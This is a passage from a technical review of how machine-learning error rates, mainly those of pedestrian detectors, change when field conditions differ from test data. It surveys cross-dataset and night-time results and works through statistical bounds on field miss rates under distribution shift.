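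Broader training data narrow the gap. After training first on a varied collection of street and surveillance images and then on EuroCity Persons, Cascade R-CNN had a miss rate of 2.5% on Caltech, less than half its rate when trained on Caltech itself. Size alone is not enough, however. In *Descriptor* (2026), a comparison of infrared datasets, models trained on a dataset far larger than most of the others still transferred poorly. A newer architecture did not remove the problem either. In a follow-up study, *Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2022), a transformer network performed worse under large shifts than the older convolutional networks did.

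Some of the drop in scores between datasets could come from naming, because one dataset may label "rider" what another labels "person". Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* by replacing each predicted label with the nearest one in the new dataset's vocabulary. Scores improved only modestly, so most of the drop had other causes.

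Bhowmick and colleagues ran a similar comparison with lidar. A detector trained on KITTI's scans scored 48.0% on KITTI and 22.3% on A2D2, a dataset from the carmaker Audi. They conclude that lidar detectors are more sensitive to a change of dataset than camera detectors, partly because scanners differ in the density and geometry of their points. Their numbers do not clearly support this. The camera detector lost far more when it moved from KITTI to BDD100K, and a second table lists the KITTI lidar detector at only 13.0% on KITTI. The city and the labels changed along with the scanner, so the experiment cannot isolate the scanner's effect.

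### Day and night

The effect of lighting is easier to isolate, because EuroCity Persons has day and night images from the same project with the same kind of labels. George, Khalid and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles*, tested two detectors trained on the daytime images. On the easier pedestrians, both had a log-average miss rate of 4% by day. At night, the rates were 11% and 10%.

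Further training on 4,000 real night images reduced the first detector's miss rate from 11% to 7%, so some of the gap remained. Artificial night images made from daytime ones lowered it to 9%. Images from two other generators raised it to 14% and 28%, so images that look dark to a person are not necessarily useful substitutes for night data.

Detectors do even worse at night when it rains. In *Let Synthetic Data Shine* (2025), a detector trained on clear daytime images, using a method designed to help it transfer to other conditions, had a mean average precision of 40.2% on clear nights and 20.2% on rainy nights.

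Track tests measure the whole car. Hsu, in *Verification and Validation of Machine Learning Applications in Advanced Driving Assistance Systems*, analysed tests of eleven cars from model year 2020, carried out under the US road safety agency NHTSA. Each car approached an adult mannequin at 40 km/h on a track without street lighting. The mannequin crossed the road, stood still or walked away from the car. Adding up the results for all the cars gives:

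| Light | Runs | Runs without a collision warning |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 190 | 16 (8%) |
| Night, high beam | 191 | 32 (17%) |
| Night, low beam | 152 | 50 (33%) |

The software may detect a pedestrian without issuing a warning, so a missing warning does not always mean a missed pedestrian. The averages also hide large differences between cars. One car warned in all 18 daytime runs and in none of its 11 low-beam runs. Another never warned in 19 runs with a crossing mannequin, in any light, but warned in 15 of 19 runs when the mannequin was not crossing. Two cars warned in every run. One of them had 54 runs, which by the rule of three shows only that its rate of missed warnings is below about 6%.

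Automatic braking in newer cars is better at avoiding pedestrians at night. In tests by the American motoring organization AAA, a robotic adult crossed in front of cars travelling at 25 mph. Carrier Management (2025) reports that the cars avoided none of the night-time collisions in 2019 and 60% in 2025. In between, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) introduced its own night test. Its *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that 4 of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned a basic score or no credit. Claims Journal's *IIHS* (2025) reports that the institute also found, from crash records, that automatic braking reduces pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but has a negligible effect on dark roads.

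### Clothing, age and posture

Clothing that helps human drivers see pedestrians can make a car worse at detecting them. AAA dressed its robot in the high-visibility clothing that roadside assistance workers wear. At night, the results ranged from better avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to AASHTO Journal's *AAA*. In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested three 2023 models, from Honda, Mazda and Subaru, for the IIHS, varying the clothing and road lighting. Automotive Dive reports that reflective strips hindered some of the systems. A tester who assumed that bright clothing makes pedestrians easier to detect might have left it out of the test.

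*Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023) compared eight pedestrian detectors and found that their average miss rate was about 20 percentage points higher for children than for adults. Average miss rates were similar for men and women, and for people with light and dark skin. A detector tested mostly on adults would therefore miss a larger share of pedestrians near a school than it did in testing, even if the road and weather were the same.

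How often detectors miss pedestrians also depends on posture. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians from EuroCity Persons. With a fairly low confidence threshold, the average miss rate was 22.5%. It was 6.8 points higher for people with their legs together than for people in a walking stance, and 6.3 points higher for people seen from the side than from behind. People crossing the road are usually seen from the side. Hiding a lower-body joint, as a parked car would, raised the miss rate by an average of 21.1 points, while hiding a part of the head raised it by 4.7 points.

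Khoshkdahan and colleagues found the smallest gaps in Cascade R-CNN, which also had the lowest miss rate. With no confidence threshold, it missed 1.2% of people overall, and its gap between side and back views was only 0.4 points. ALFNet, at the threshold used for the averages, missed 34.1% and had a gap of 9.8 points. Both gaps are about a third of the detector's overall miss rate, so in relative terms Cascade R-CNN's bias was about as large as ALFNet's.

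### Aircraft and sepsis

Similar gaps appear outside driving. *Artificial Intelligence Certification in Operational Environments* (Cody, Adams and colleagues, 2020) describes a model trained to recognize aircraft in about 22,000 images from Southern California. On about 10,000 images from Northern California, its accuracy was 93%, below the 98% the researchers wanted. The paper reports no measured accuracy for Southern California, so the size of the drop is unknown.

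The researchers then looked for combinations of image properties, such as brightness and colour, that occurred in the north but not in the south. Adding about 150 northern images with these combinations to the training data raised accuracy to 96% or 97%, whereas the same number of random northern images raised it to 95%. The comparison favours the targeted images, because the researchers also removed them from the test set. If the model had got all 150 wrong, their removal alone would have raised accuracy by about 1.4 points, which could account for most of the advantage over random images. Retraining the last convolutional layer on most of the northern data gave 98% accuracy.

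In medicine, testing a model on patients from elsewhere is called external validation. *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Miller, 2022) lists models for sepsis and pneumonia among those that failed badly at a new hospital. The best-known case is a sepsis warning system from the medical-records company Epic. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of the system on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The system gave no alert for 67% of the sepsis cases, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays.

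When a hospital tested Epic's sepsis model, the area under the curve was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. This measure is the chance that the model gives a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it, so guessing would give 0.5. It does not depend on how common sepsis is, so label shift alone cannot explain the fall. Either the patients and their records were different, or the hospital and Epic defined sepsis differently, which would be concept shift.

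### Rebuilding the benchmarks

A drop on new data does not have to come from a shift. The old score may have been too high because developers had used the same test set for years to choose their models. Replications of two well-known benchmarks tried to separate these explanations:

old accuracy − new accuracy = overfitting to the old test + difference between the data sources + chance

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories. They collected 10,000 new images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. On average, models were about 12 percentage points less accurate on the new images than on the original test set, and the best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

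Each point of progress on the old images corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ones, so the better models lost less. If overfitting were the cause, the latest models should have lost the most, because their developers had had the most chances to tune them to the old test. The choice of images mattered much more, even among photographs of the same categories collected in the same way. Crowd workers had judged how clearly each photograph showed its category. When Recht and colleagues kept only clearer photographs, the drop shrank to about 3 points, and with the clearest ones accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

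Miller did the same for SQuAD, a benchmark of questions about Wikipedia articles, and separated the two causes more cleanly. One new test set used other Wikipedia articles, so only the examples changed. Scores held up, and Miller found no evidence of overfitting after more than five years of reuse. Three further sets used text from other sources. The average score, which rates from 0 to 100 how well a model's answer matches the right one, fell by 3.8 points on New York Times articles, 14.0 on Reddit posts and 17.4 on Amazon reviews.

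Many models make the same mistakes, which may partly explain the lack of overfitting. Miller shows that this similarity limits the damage from reusing a test set. This is reassuring for benchmarks, but a replication with 10,000 images has a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points at 80% accuracy. It could not detect overfitting that hid one miss in 100,000, even though that is ten times the miss rate in the example claim.

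Newer models score higher on both versions of ImageNet. One from *Model soups* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reached 90.9% accuracy on the original and 84.2% on the replication. That gap of 6.7 points is smaller than the 10.7 points for the best model in 2019, but the newer model's error rate was still about 1.7 times as high on the replication as on the original, compared with 1.6 times for the 2019 model.

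### Accuracy on the line

The replications also showed that models mostly kept their ranking. Miller and colleagues then studied more than 100,000 models and over 60 shifts. When they plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its ordinary test accuracy, the points often lay close to a straight line. The fit was best when they converted each accuracy to the matching point on the normal curve. Changing the architecture, the training method or the amount of training data usually moved a model along the line rather than away from it.

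A developer who has already tested several models in the new conditions can use the line to predict how well the next model will do there, but without those tests the line's slope and intercept are unknown.

There are known exceptions. On images of tissue samples from different hospitals, and on some artificially corrupted photographs, models with the same ordinary accuracy performed very differently after the shift. Models trained on much broader data can also lie above the line. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures from the internet, with a conventional network. Both scored 76.2% on ImageNet, but on the replication CLIP scored 70.1% and the conventional network 64.3%.

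The pedestrian detectors in the table above also break the pattern. After training on Caltech, BGCNet misses fewer people than Cascade R-CNN or Faster R-CNN on the Caltech test, but more than either of them on CityPersons. A carmaker that chose among the three by their Caltech results would have picked the one that missed the most people on the German streets in CityPersons.

### From percentage points to one in a million

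None of these models had an error rate anywhere near one in a million, so applying their results to the example claim means extrapolating a long way. The result depends on how one describes the change:

| Shift | Error before | Error after | Increase in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day to night, easier pedestrians | 4% | 11% | 7 | 2.8 |
| Day to night, all pedestrians | 14% | 20% | 6 | 1.4 |
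| Old to new ImageNet, 2019 model | 17.1% | 27.8% | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Old to new ImageNet, 2022 model | 9.1% | 15.8% | 6.7 | 1.7 |
| Caltech to CityPersons, BGCNet | 4.1% | 41.4% | 37.3 | 10 |

Adding 7 points to a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ would predict that the car misses 7% of pedestrians at night, which is far too pessimistic for a detector that good. Multiplying by the ratio would predict about 3×10⁻⁶, which seems more plausible, but there is no evidence that the ratio holds over four orders of magnitude.

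Extending the straight line to very low error rates is also unreliable, because accuracies between 80% and 90% do not determine its slope precisely enough. On the normal-curve scale, the line through the two ImageNet models has a slope of 1.07 and maps an error of 10⁻⁶ to 1.5×10⁻⁶. A line that still passed through the newer model would map the same error to 5×10⁻⁶ if its slope were 1.0, and to 2.3×10⁻⁵ if its slope were 0.9.

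The ratio could also be much larger than any in the table. Suppose that one encounter in 10,000 involves clothing that makes the car fail to detect the pedestrian, as happened in some of AAA's tests, and that the test data contained no such clothing. This would raise the miss rate of a detector that otherwise misses 4% of people to only 4.01%, a difference too small to show up in any benchmark. But it would raise the miss rate of the detector in the example claim from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, a hundredfold increase.

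The measured drops are therefore good evidence against assuming that the test error carries over to new conditions, but they cannot show how much to correct the claimed rate. To correct it, the developers would need a test in the new conditions large enough to show such a low rate. Even if a detector had found all 194,909 pedestrians that Khoshkdahan and colleagues used, and each had been a separate encounter, the upper bound on its miss rate would be 1.5×10⁻⁵, fifteen times the claimed rate.

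## Bounding field error when conditions differ from the test

Developers cannot use error rates measured on other detectors to correct the example claim. But if they know something about what changes between test and use, they can calculate an upper bound on how much the miss rate could rise. Knowing how the mix of conditions changes is most useful.

### A known change of mix

Suppose a test covers several classes of conditions and the detector misses no pedestrians. Let nᵢ be the number of test pedestrians in class i, qᵢ the unknown miss rate in that class, and pᵢ the share of pedestrian encounters in the field that belong to it. The field miss rate is Σ pᵢqᵢ, and Bishop and Povyakalo derive an upper bound on it.

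The chance of getting through the whole test without a miss is

Π (1 − qᵢ)^nᵢ ≤ e^(−Σ nᵢqᵢ)

As in the Clopper-Pearson method, the bound rules out any set of miss rates that would make this chance smaller than α, where 1 − α is the confidence. The remaining sets all satisfy

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln(1/α)

The next step is to find the highest field miss rate that this limit allows. Raising qᵢ a little uses up the limit in proportion to nᵢ and adds to the field miss rate in proportion to pᵢ. In the worst case, all the misses therefore fall in the class where pᵢ/nᵢ is largest, which gives

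field miss rate ≤ max(pᵢ/nᵢ) × ln(1/α)

If each class is as common in use as in the test, pᵢ/nᵢ is the same for every class and the formula reduces to the rule of three.

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate this with 3,000 failure-free tests in five classes. In the changed mix, class 3 becomes 10 percentage points more common and class 5 becomes 10 points less common:

| Class | Tests | Share of tests | Share in changed use | pᵢ/nᵢ × 3.0 |
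|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 234 | 7.8% | 7.8% | 1.0×10⁻³ |
| 2 | 540 | 18% | 18% | 1.0×10⁻³ |
| 3 | 6 | 0.2% | 10.2% | 51×10⁻³ |
| 4 | 720 | 24% | 24% | 1.0×10⁻³ |
| 5 | 1,500 | 50% | 40% | 0.8×10⁻³ |

The 95% bound is 1.0×10⁻³ with the original mix. For the changed mix, the formula gives 51×10⁻³, which is a little higher than the exact value of 40×10⁻³ because the exponential approximation is poor for a class with only six tests. Six tests without a failure show only that the failure rate in class 3 is below 39%, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%.

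The formula has the same effect as discarding tests from the other classes until the remaining tests match the new mix. Class 3 keeps its six tests, and only 59 of the 3,000 tests still count. An older formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) × Σ pᵢ²/nᵢ, averages the ratios instead of taking the largest. For the changed mix it gives about 6×10⁻³, far below the exact bound. Bishop and Povyakalo print 2.07×10⁻³ for this value.

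Adding 300 tests in class 3 brings the bound for this change back to 1.0×10⁻³. Bishop and Povyakalo report 2.2×10⁻³ after the same addition (their formula gives 2.3×10⁻³) because they let any one of the five classes become 10 percentage points more common. The worst case is then growth in class 1, which has 234 tests. Adding 300 tests to every class, 1,500 in all, keeps the original bound whichever class grows.

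For a pedestrian detector, suppose the test has 3,000,000 pedestrians and no misses, which gives a bound of 10⁻⁶ if the mix matches. If night cases make up 1% of the test and 10% of use, the bound becomes

0.1/30,000 × 3.0 = 10⁻⁵

Testing on another 270,000 night pedestrians without a miss would bring the bound back to 10⁻⁶. For a test with one miss, 4.74 replaces 3.0, as it did for a single class, so if the million pedestrians behind the example claim include 10,000 at night, the bound is 4.7×10⁻⁵.

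The bound also depends on whose use the developers have in mind. For a taxi fleet with 60% of its encounters at night, the bound from the larger test is 6×10⁻⁵. *Guidelines for Statistical Testing* (Strigini and Littlewood, 1997), written for the European Space Agency, explains that an average profile is enough to predict the total number of failures over many installations, but a dangerous plant that needs its own licence also needs its own profile. A city deciding whether to admit automated cars is in much the same position as the plant's regulator. Pai adds that a miss probability is constant only while the distribution of inputs is stable, so a claim must state the period it covers. If night encounters average 10% over the year but reach 20% in December, the December bound is 2×10⁻⁵.

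### Extra tests for uncertain frequencies

Developers rarely know the shares exactly, but for rare classes they can make up for this with relatively few extra tests. Suppose they estimate that one encounter in a million involves a person lying in the road, but think it could be one in 10,000. A test of 3,000,000 encounters that matches their estimate would contain about three such people, and the bound could rise almost a hundredfold if the higher figure is right. Bishop and Povyakalo propose adding N × Δp tests of the rare class, where N is the size of the test and Δp is the uncertainty in the share. In this example, that means about 300 more tests with a person lying in the road.

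If the developers know only that no class exceeds a share p_max, every class needs

nᵢ = p_max × ln(1/α) / target miss rate

If there are 20 classes and none makes up more than 10% of encounters, a target error rate of 10⁻⁶ requires testing on 300,000 pedestrians per class, or 6 million in all, twice as many as when the mix is known. If the testers know nothing about each class's share of encounters, they need 3 million per class, or 60 million in all.

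*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on language models, treats the profile itself as uncertain. It uses the imprecise Dirichlet model, which turns a usage log into a range for each share instead of a single estimate. If mₖ of M logged demands fall in class k, the range runs from mₖ/(M + s) to (mₖ + s)/(M + s), where the assessor chooses s, often 1 or 2. With s = 2, a class that never appears in a log of 10,000 demands could still have a share of up to about 2×10⁻⁴. A cautious assessor could put the upper ends of these ranges into Bishop and Povyakalo's formula.

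### Changes inside a class

All these bounds assume that the detector's miss rate within each class is the same in use as it was in the test. Strigini and Littlewood state the same condition for calculating a program's reliability in a new environment without new tests. The reliability in each mode of operation must not change, and only the time spent in each mode may differ.

The condition can fail without leaving any trace in the test results. Suppose the testers filmed all 30,000 night pedestrians on lit streets, but half of the night encounters in use happen on unlit streets, where the detector misses one person in 1,000. These misses add

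0.1 × 0.5 × 10⁻³ = 5×10⁻⁵

to the field miss rate, which is five times the bound of 10⁻⁵. If the developers had separated lit from unlit streets, they would have found no tests at all in the unlit class. Nothing would then limit the miss rate there, and the bound would be 5%, the whole share of that class. The same test thus supports a bound of 10⁻⁵ or 5%, depending on whether somebody thought of street lighting.

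Strigini and Littlewood give an example from conventional software, a control program that behaves quite differently inside a narrow range of critical temperatures, which occurs 1% of the time. They advise testers to treat that range separately and fix its share of the tests, perhaps even above 1%. The engineers in the example know about the critical range, but a neural network's developers usually have no comparable description of where its behaviour changes.

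### Weighting each example

Developers can also adjust for a change of mix without dividing the data into classes. Let P be the distribution of cases in use, as before, and T the distribution the test data come from. Each case gets a weight equal to its probability in use divided by its probability in the test:

w(x, y) = P(x, y)/T(x, y)

The field error is then an average over the test distribution, because T cancels:

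field error = Σ P × L = Σ T × (P/T) × L = average of w × L over T

Statisticians call this importance weighting or importance sampling, and the estimate from n test examples is (1/n) Σ wᵢLᵢ. In the night example, each night pedestrian has a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10 and each daytime pedestrian 0.90/0.99 = 0.91. If the one miss in the example claim happened by day, the estimated field miss rate is 0.91×10⁻⁶. If it happened at night, the estimate is 10⁻⁵, about eleven times as high.

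Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2020), in *Evaluating Model Robustness to Dataset Shift*, warn that the variance can be high if the two distributions are very different. For zero-one loss it is

variance = (average of w² × L over T − field error²)/n

When misses are rare, this variance is close to that of a test drawn directly from use, multiplied by the average weight of the cases missed in use. If the detector misses people only at night, that weight is 10, and the 3,000,000 weighted pedestrians give no more precision than 300,000 sampled from the road. A common formula for the effective sample size, n divided by the average of w², gives 1.65 million. This is too high because the formula averages over all pedestrians, including those in daytime, whom the detector never misses.

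If the test has no misses, the weighted estimate is zero and so is its estimated variance, whatever the weights. The developers then need a bound instead of an estimate. No case counts for more than the largest weight, so

field error ≤ largest weight × error on the test distribution

If the largest weight is 10 and the error bound on the test distribution is 10⁻⁶, this inequality again gives a field error bound of 10⁻⁵. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula is the same inequality for data divided into classes.

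Weighting fails completely where the test distribution has no examples, because the weight would require division by zero. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of an intensive care unit, which can have events that never occur in an emergency department, so emergency department data alone cannot show how a model would handle them. Weights calculated from the inputs alone also require each input to have the same correct label in both distributions, as Mohri assumes in lecture slides on correcting a biased sample.

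Cases that are very rare in the test source are almost as bad as cases missing from it. Suppose the detector misses everyone on a certain kind of vehicle, which appears in one encounter in 10,000 in use but only one in 10 million in the test source. Each such encounter in the test then has a weight of 1,000, and these people add 10⁻⁴ to the true miss rate. If each test has a million encounters, about nine tests in ten contain no such person, so their estimates omit this contribution. The tenth usually contains one, which makes the estimated contribution 10⁻³. Almost every test therefore gives the wrong answer, even though the average over many tests is right.

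For camera images, the weights are also unknown, because nobody can calculate how probable a photograph is. Developers have to estimate the weights, usually from unlabelled images recorded while the system is in use.

### An unknown change

Without class shares or weights, the developers can still use a general limit on how much the error can change. The total variation distance D between P and T is the largest difference in probability that the two distributions give to any set of cases:

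D = max over all sets S of |P(S) − T(S)|

Let A be the set of all cases, each an input with its correct answer, that the model gets wrong. The field error is P(A), and the error on the test distribution is T(A). Since A is one of the sets in the definition of D,

|field error − error on the test distribution| ≤ D

which completes the proof. Nobody can improve this limit without knowing something about A. A model that is wrong exactly on the cases that are more common in use than in the test has a field error higher by the full amount D.

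If the test shows that the miss rate is at most 10⁻⁶, the field miss rate is at most 10⁻⁶ + D. To show that the field miss rate is at most 2×10⁻⁶, the developers would have to know that D is at most 10⁻⁶.

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) point out in *A theory of learning from different domains* that one cannot accurately estimate this distance from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. For example, two collections of photographs from the same street at the same hour will have no image in common, so a direct comparison would put D at 1, its maximum. Sorting the images into classes helps, but not nearly enough. If two random samples of a million encounters each come from the same source and fall into 1,000 equally common classes, their class shares will typically differ by a total variation distance of about 1.8%. The true distance is zero, so this is 18,000 times the largest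 error allowed.

Strigini and Littlewood wrote in 1997 that inaccuracies in a test profile that hardly matter for a claimed failure rate of 10⁻³ would seriously compromise confidence in a claim of 10⁻⁶. They added that there is no definitive way to measure how accurate a test profile is, even once the true profile is known from operation.

A small gap in the test data can invalidate the claim. Suppose one kind of encounter, such as people lying on the road, makes up one in 10,000 encounters in use but never appears in the test source. If the detector misses 10% of these people, they add 10⁻⁵ to the miss rate. To keep the addition below 10⁻⁶, the detector may miss no more than 1% of them. Once somebody has identified this kind of encounter, 300 examples without a miss are enough to show that, by the rule of three. A random sample of 3,000,000 encounters from actual use would reveal the problem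 even if nobody had identified this kind of encounter, because the sample would include about 300 of these people and about 30 misses.

### Worst-case certificates

Some researchers calculate the highest error that any distribution within a chosen distance of the test distribution could produce. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, do this with the Hellinger distance H, defined by

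H² = 1 − Σ √(P(x) × T(x))

It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. If the error on the test distribution is ε and the distance is at most ρ, their certificate for zero-one loss is

field error ≤ ε + 2(1 − ρ²) √(ρ²(2 − ρ²)) √(ε(1 − ε)) + ρ²(2 − ρ²)(1 − 2ε)

When ε and ρ are small, this is close to (√ε + √2 × ρ)². The formula requires no information about the model's internals, so it applies to networks of any size. Earlier certificates required a limit on how sharply the model's output can change, which is hard to calculate for a large network.

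With ε = 10⁻⁶, the certificate gives 5.8×10⁻⁶ at a distance of 0.001, 2.3×10⁻⁴ at 0.01 and 2.0% at 0.1. To guarantee a field miss rate below 2×10⁻⁶, the distance must be no more than 0.0003. The following table compares the upper limits that three methods place on the field miss rate, if the miss rate on the test distribution is at most 10⁻⁶:

| Change in use | Total variation | Hellinger certificate | Known class shares |
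|---|---|---|---|
| Night rises from 1% to 10% of encounters | 9% | 4.9% | 10⁻⁵ |
| One encounter in 10,000 is of an untested kind | 1.0×10⁻⁴ | 1.2×10⁻⁴ | 1.0×10⁻⁴ |

In the first row, knowing the class shares makes the limit thousands of times tighter. The two distances measure only how much has changed, so their limits must allow for a detector that fails on exactly the extra night cases. Class shares let the developers use their test result that the detector found all 30,000 night pedestrians. In the second row, class shares don't help, because all three methods must allow for the detector missing everyone of the untested kind.

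Weber and colleagues tested the certificate on 100,000 randomly altered mixes of the ten categories in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. It held, with actual errors well below the limit, partly because a random mix is seldom the worst one. In an experiment with coloured digits, the actual error came much closer to the limit, which suggests that the worst case is of more than theoretical interest. The digits 0 to 4 were green and 5 to 9 were red in the training data, and the colours were reversed in the test data. The classifier had learned the colour instead of the shape, so it failed on the very cases that the shift introduced.

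The certificate's finite-sample version uses Hoeffding's inequality, which has a margin of more than 10⁻³ at a million examples. For a miss rate, developers could instead use the exact binomial bound as ε in the formula, which gives 1.3×10⁻⁵ for the example claim at a distance of 0.001. They would still have to justify the distance, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that estimating it from data "remains largely an open problem".

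Subbaswamy and colleagues look for the worst subpopulation of a given size within the test data, so they do not need the distance. The evaluator chooses which factors may change, which excludes many implausible shifts. In a hospital, for example, doctors might order different blood tests while the patients' ages stay the same. For a subpopulation that makes up a tenth of the data, the miss rate can be at most ten times the overall rate, so a rate of 10⁻⁶ becomes at most 10⁻⁵. But the method can only reweight the test data, so it cannot bound the error on kinds of cases that the data does not include.

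### Bounds from domain adaptation

Ben-David and colleagues wanted to know when a model trained on one source of data will work on another, such as a spam filter for a new user. Their bound replaces the total variation distance with a smaller one that considers only the mistakes a given family of models could make. Let Δ be the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the family, between how often the pair disagree in use and how often they disagree on the test distribution. Then

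field error ≤ error on the test distribution + Δ + λ

where λ is the smallest total error that any single model in the family can achieve on the two distributions together.

The proof compares the developers' model with the model that achieves λ, here called the reference model. In use, the developers' model's error rate is at most the reference model's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. They disagree at most Δ more often in use than on the test distribution, where their disagreement rate is at most the sum of their error rates. Combining these inequalities gives the bound, where λ is the sum of the reference model's error rates in use and on the test distribution.

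Developers can estimate Δ from unlabelled images, but the guarantee needs an enormous number of them. The theorem adds a sampling term of

4 √((2d ln(2m) + ln(2/δ))/m)

where d is the VC dimension of the family and m the number of unlabelled examples from each source. With d = 10⁵ and m = 1,000,000, this term is 6.8, although no error rate can exceed 1. Reducing it to 10⁻⁶ would take about 1.5×10²⁰ images from each source.

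Estimating λ requires labels from use. If two carmakers' rules give different labels to the same person on an electric scooter, no model can satisfy both, so λ is greater than zero, but the unlabelled images would not show this. Ben-David and colleagues expect λ to be small in most practical applications, but here "small" would have to mean less than one in a million. Showing that takes millions of labelled examples from use, and developers who had those could test the detector on them directly.

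If the developers measure only recall, every input contains a pedestrian, so a model that always answers "pedestrian" is never wrong on either distribution and λ is zero. But they would need field images that are known to contain pedestrians, and picking those out requires labels too.

### What newer bounds change

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, show that a later family of bounds has a more basic flaw. These bounds replace λ with the average difference between the labelling rules of the two sources. If some inputs occur only in use, the test source has no labelling rule for them, so the average could be almost anything. Chen and Xia instead match each case in one source with nearby cases in the other, using optimal transport, and compare the labels of the matched cases:

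field error ≤ error on the test distribution + a × (average distance between matched inputs) + b × (average difference between their labels)

The constants a and b limit how quickly the loss can change when the input or the label changes. Both distances can be estimated from samples, though the second needs labelled examples from the field.

Chen and Xia tested the bound on enzymes by training a network on 60 protein families and predicting the stability of proteins in 120 others. The estimated bound was mostly just above the actual error. For PACS, a set of 9,991 images in different artistic styles, the bound was much looser but followed the same trend as the error. The bound seems useful for comparing shifts and finding their causes, since it showed that most of the difficulty with the enzymes came from differences in labels rather than inputs.

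The bound is less suitable for showing a very low miss rate, because a yes-or-no answer changes abruptly and no finite constant limits how fast it changes. Developers could apply the bound to the detector's confidence score instead. If the detector misses a pedestrian whenever the score is below 0.5, each miss has a score error of at least 0.5, so the miss rate is at most twice the average error. Showing a miss rate of 10⁻⁶ would then require an average error below 5×10⁻⁷. A detector that gave every pedestrian a score of 0.99 would miss nobody but have an average error of 10⁻².

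Other recent bounds also keep either a term that depends on unknown labels or a sampling error that is too large. *ODD* (2025), which refers to overlap-aware estimation rather than an operational design domain, tightens the comparison where the two sources overlap. Its bound still includes λ, which disappears only if the labelling rules agree. *Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) uses information from both sources to narrow the set of possible distributions. Because field labels are unobserved, its bound keeps a term that vanishes under covariate shift, where both sources have the same labelling rule. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) separates the effect of the shift from the sampling error. For losses between 0 and 1 and a million training examples, one part of that sampling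 error alone is 2.7×10⁻³ at 95% confidence.

### Reliability cell by cell

*Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2022) combines the weighted sum with tests of how the model handles small changes to an input. The sum is taken over very small cells of the input space instead of classes.

To apply the method, the assessor first measures the smallest distance between two examples with different labels and makes the cells smaller than that, so that all inputs in a cell should have the same correct label. The assessor then estimates each cell's share by smoothing the collected data into a continuous distribution, draws random inputs from each cell, and counts how many the model gets wrong. Finally, the assessor adds up the weighted error rates and their uncertainties. If the mix of conditions changes, the assessor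 only needs to update the shares.

In the simplest example, the model separates points in a square into two classes, and the square is divided into 250 × 250 cells. The method estimates an error of 0.489%, with a 97.5% upper bound of 0.490%. That bound fits the paper's formula only if the column labelled variance contains standard deviations. If it does contain variances, the formula gives a bound of about 0.88%. But the error on held-out test data was 1.8%.

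Dong and colleagues attribute the low estimate to the model's robustness, meaning that small changes to an input rarely change its answer. But they also assume that the data follow the operational profile, and in that case the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of the field error. A small test set could explain some of the gap. Another likely cause is that, in cells without data, the method takes the model's most frequent answer as the correct label, assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell. Dong and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that it fails where the model performs very badly.

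Camera images have far too many possible cells to examine, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers (8 for pictures from a simulated underwater robot) and estimate the shares in that smaller space. They then test small changes around a random selection of the collected images. This can reveal a detector that finds a pedestrian in one image but misses the same pedestrian when a few pixels change. But it gives no weight to kinds of pedestrian absent from the collection. The version that examines every cell does include them, but if the detector consistently overlooks such a person, the method labels the cell "no pedestrian" and records no error.

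## Estimating field error from unlabelled data

If each car in a fleet of 100,000 meets one pedestrian a minute in city traffic, the fleet meets six million an hour. Labelling one million of them would take more than 60,000 hours at the pace of the KITTI recheck. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate a model's error in use from unlabelled inputs and the model's outputs. Importance weighting and the Ben-David bound use unlabelled images to compare two sources of data, but the methods below try to estimate the error itself.

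### Two worlds with the same images

Suppose that for every 10,000 pedestrians, the cars also record one dark shape at the kerb, of a kind that never appeared in the test data, and the detector reports no pedestrian there. These shapes could all be rubbish bags, in which case the detector is right, or all crouching people, in which case it misses every one. The images, the detector's outputs and the labelled test data are the same in both cases, so a method that uses nothing else must give the same estimate in both, however many unlabelled images the cars record. The true miss rates differ by 10⁻⁴, so in at least one case the estimate is wrong by at least 5×10⁻⁵, which is 50 times the miss rate in the example claim.

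Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, showed that every estimator therefore needs an assumption about the shift. The choice of assumption matters even when every kind of image appeared in the test. Consider a detector that finds people only when the image shows a clear figure:

| Image | Share of test images | Share of images in use | How many show a person in the test |
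|---|---|---|---|
| Clear figure | 40% | 20% | all |
| Dark shape | 20% | 20% | half |
| Empty road | 40% | 60% | none |

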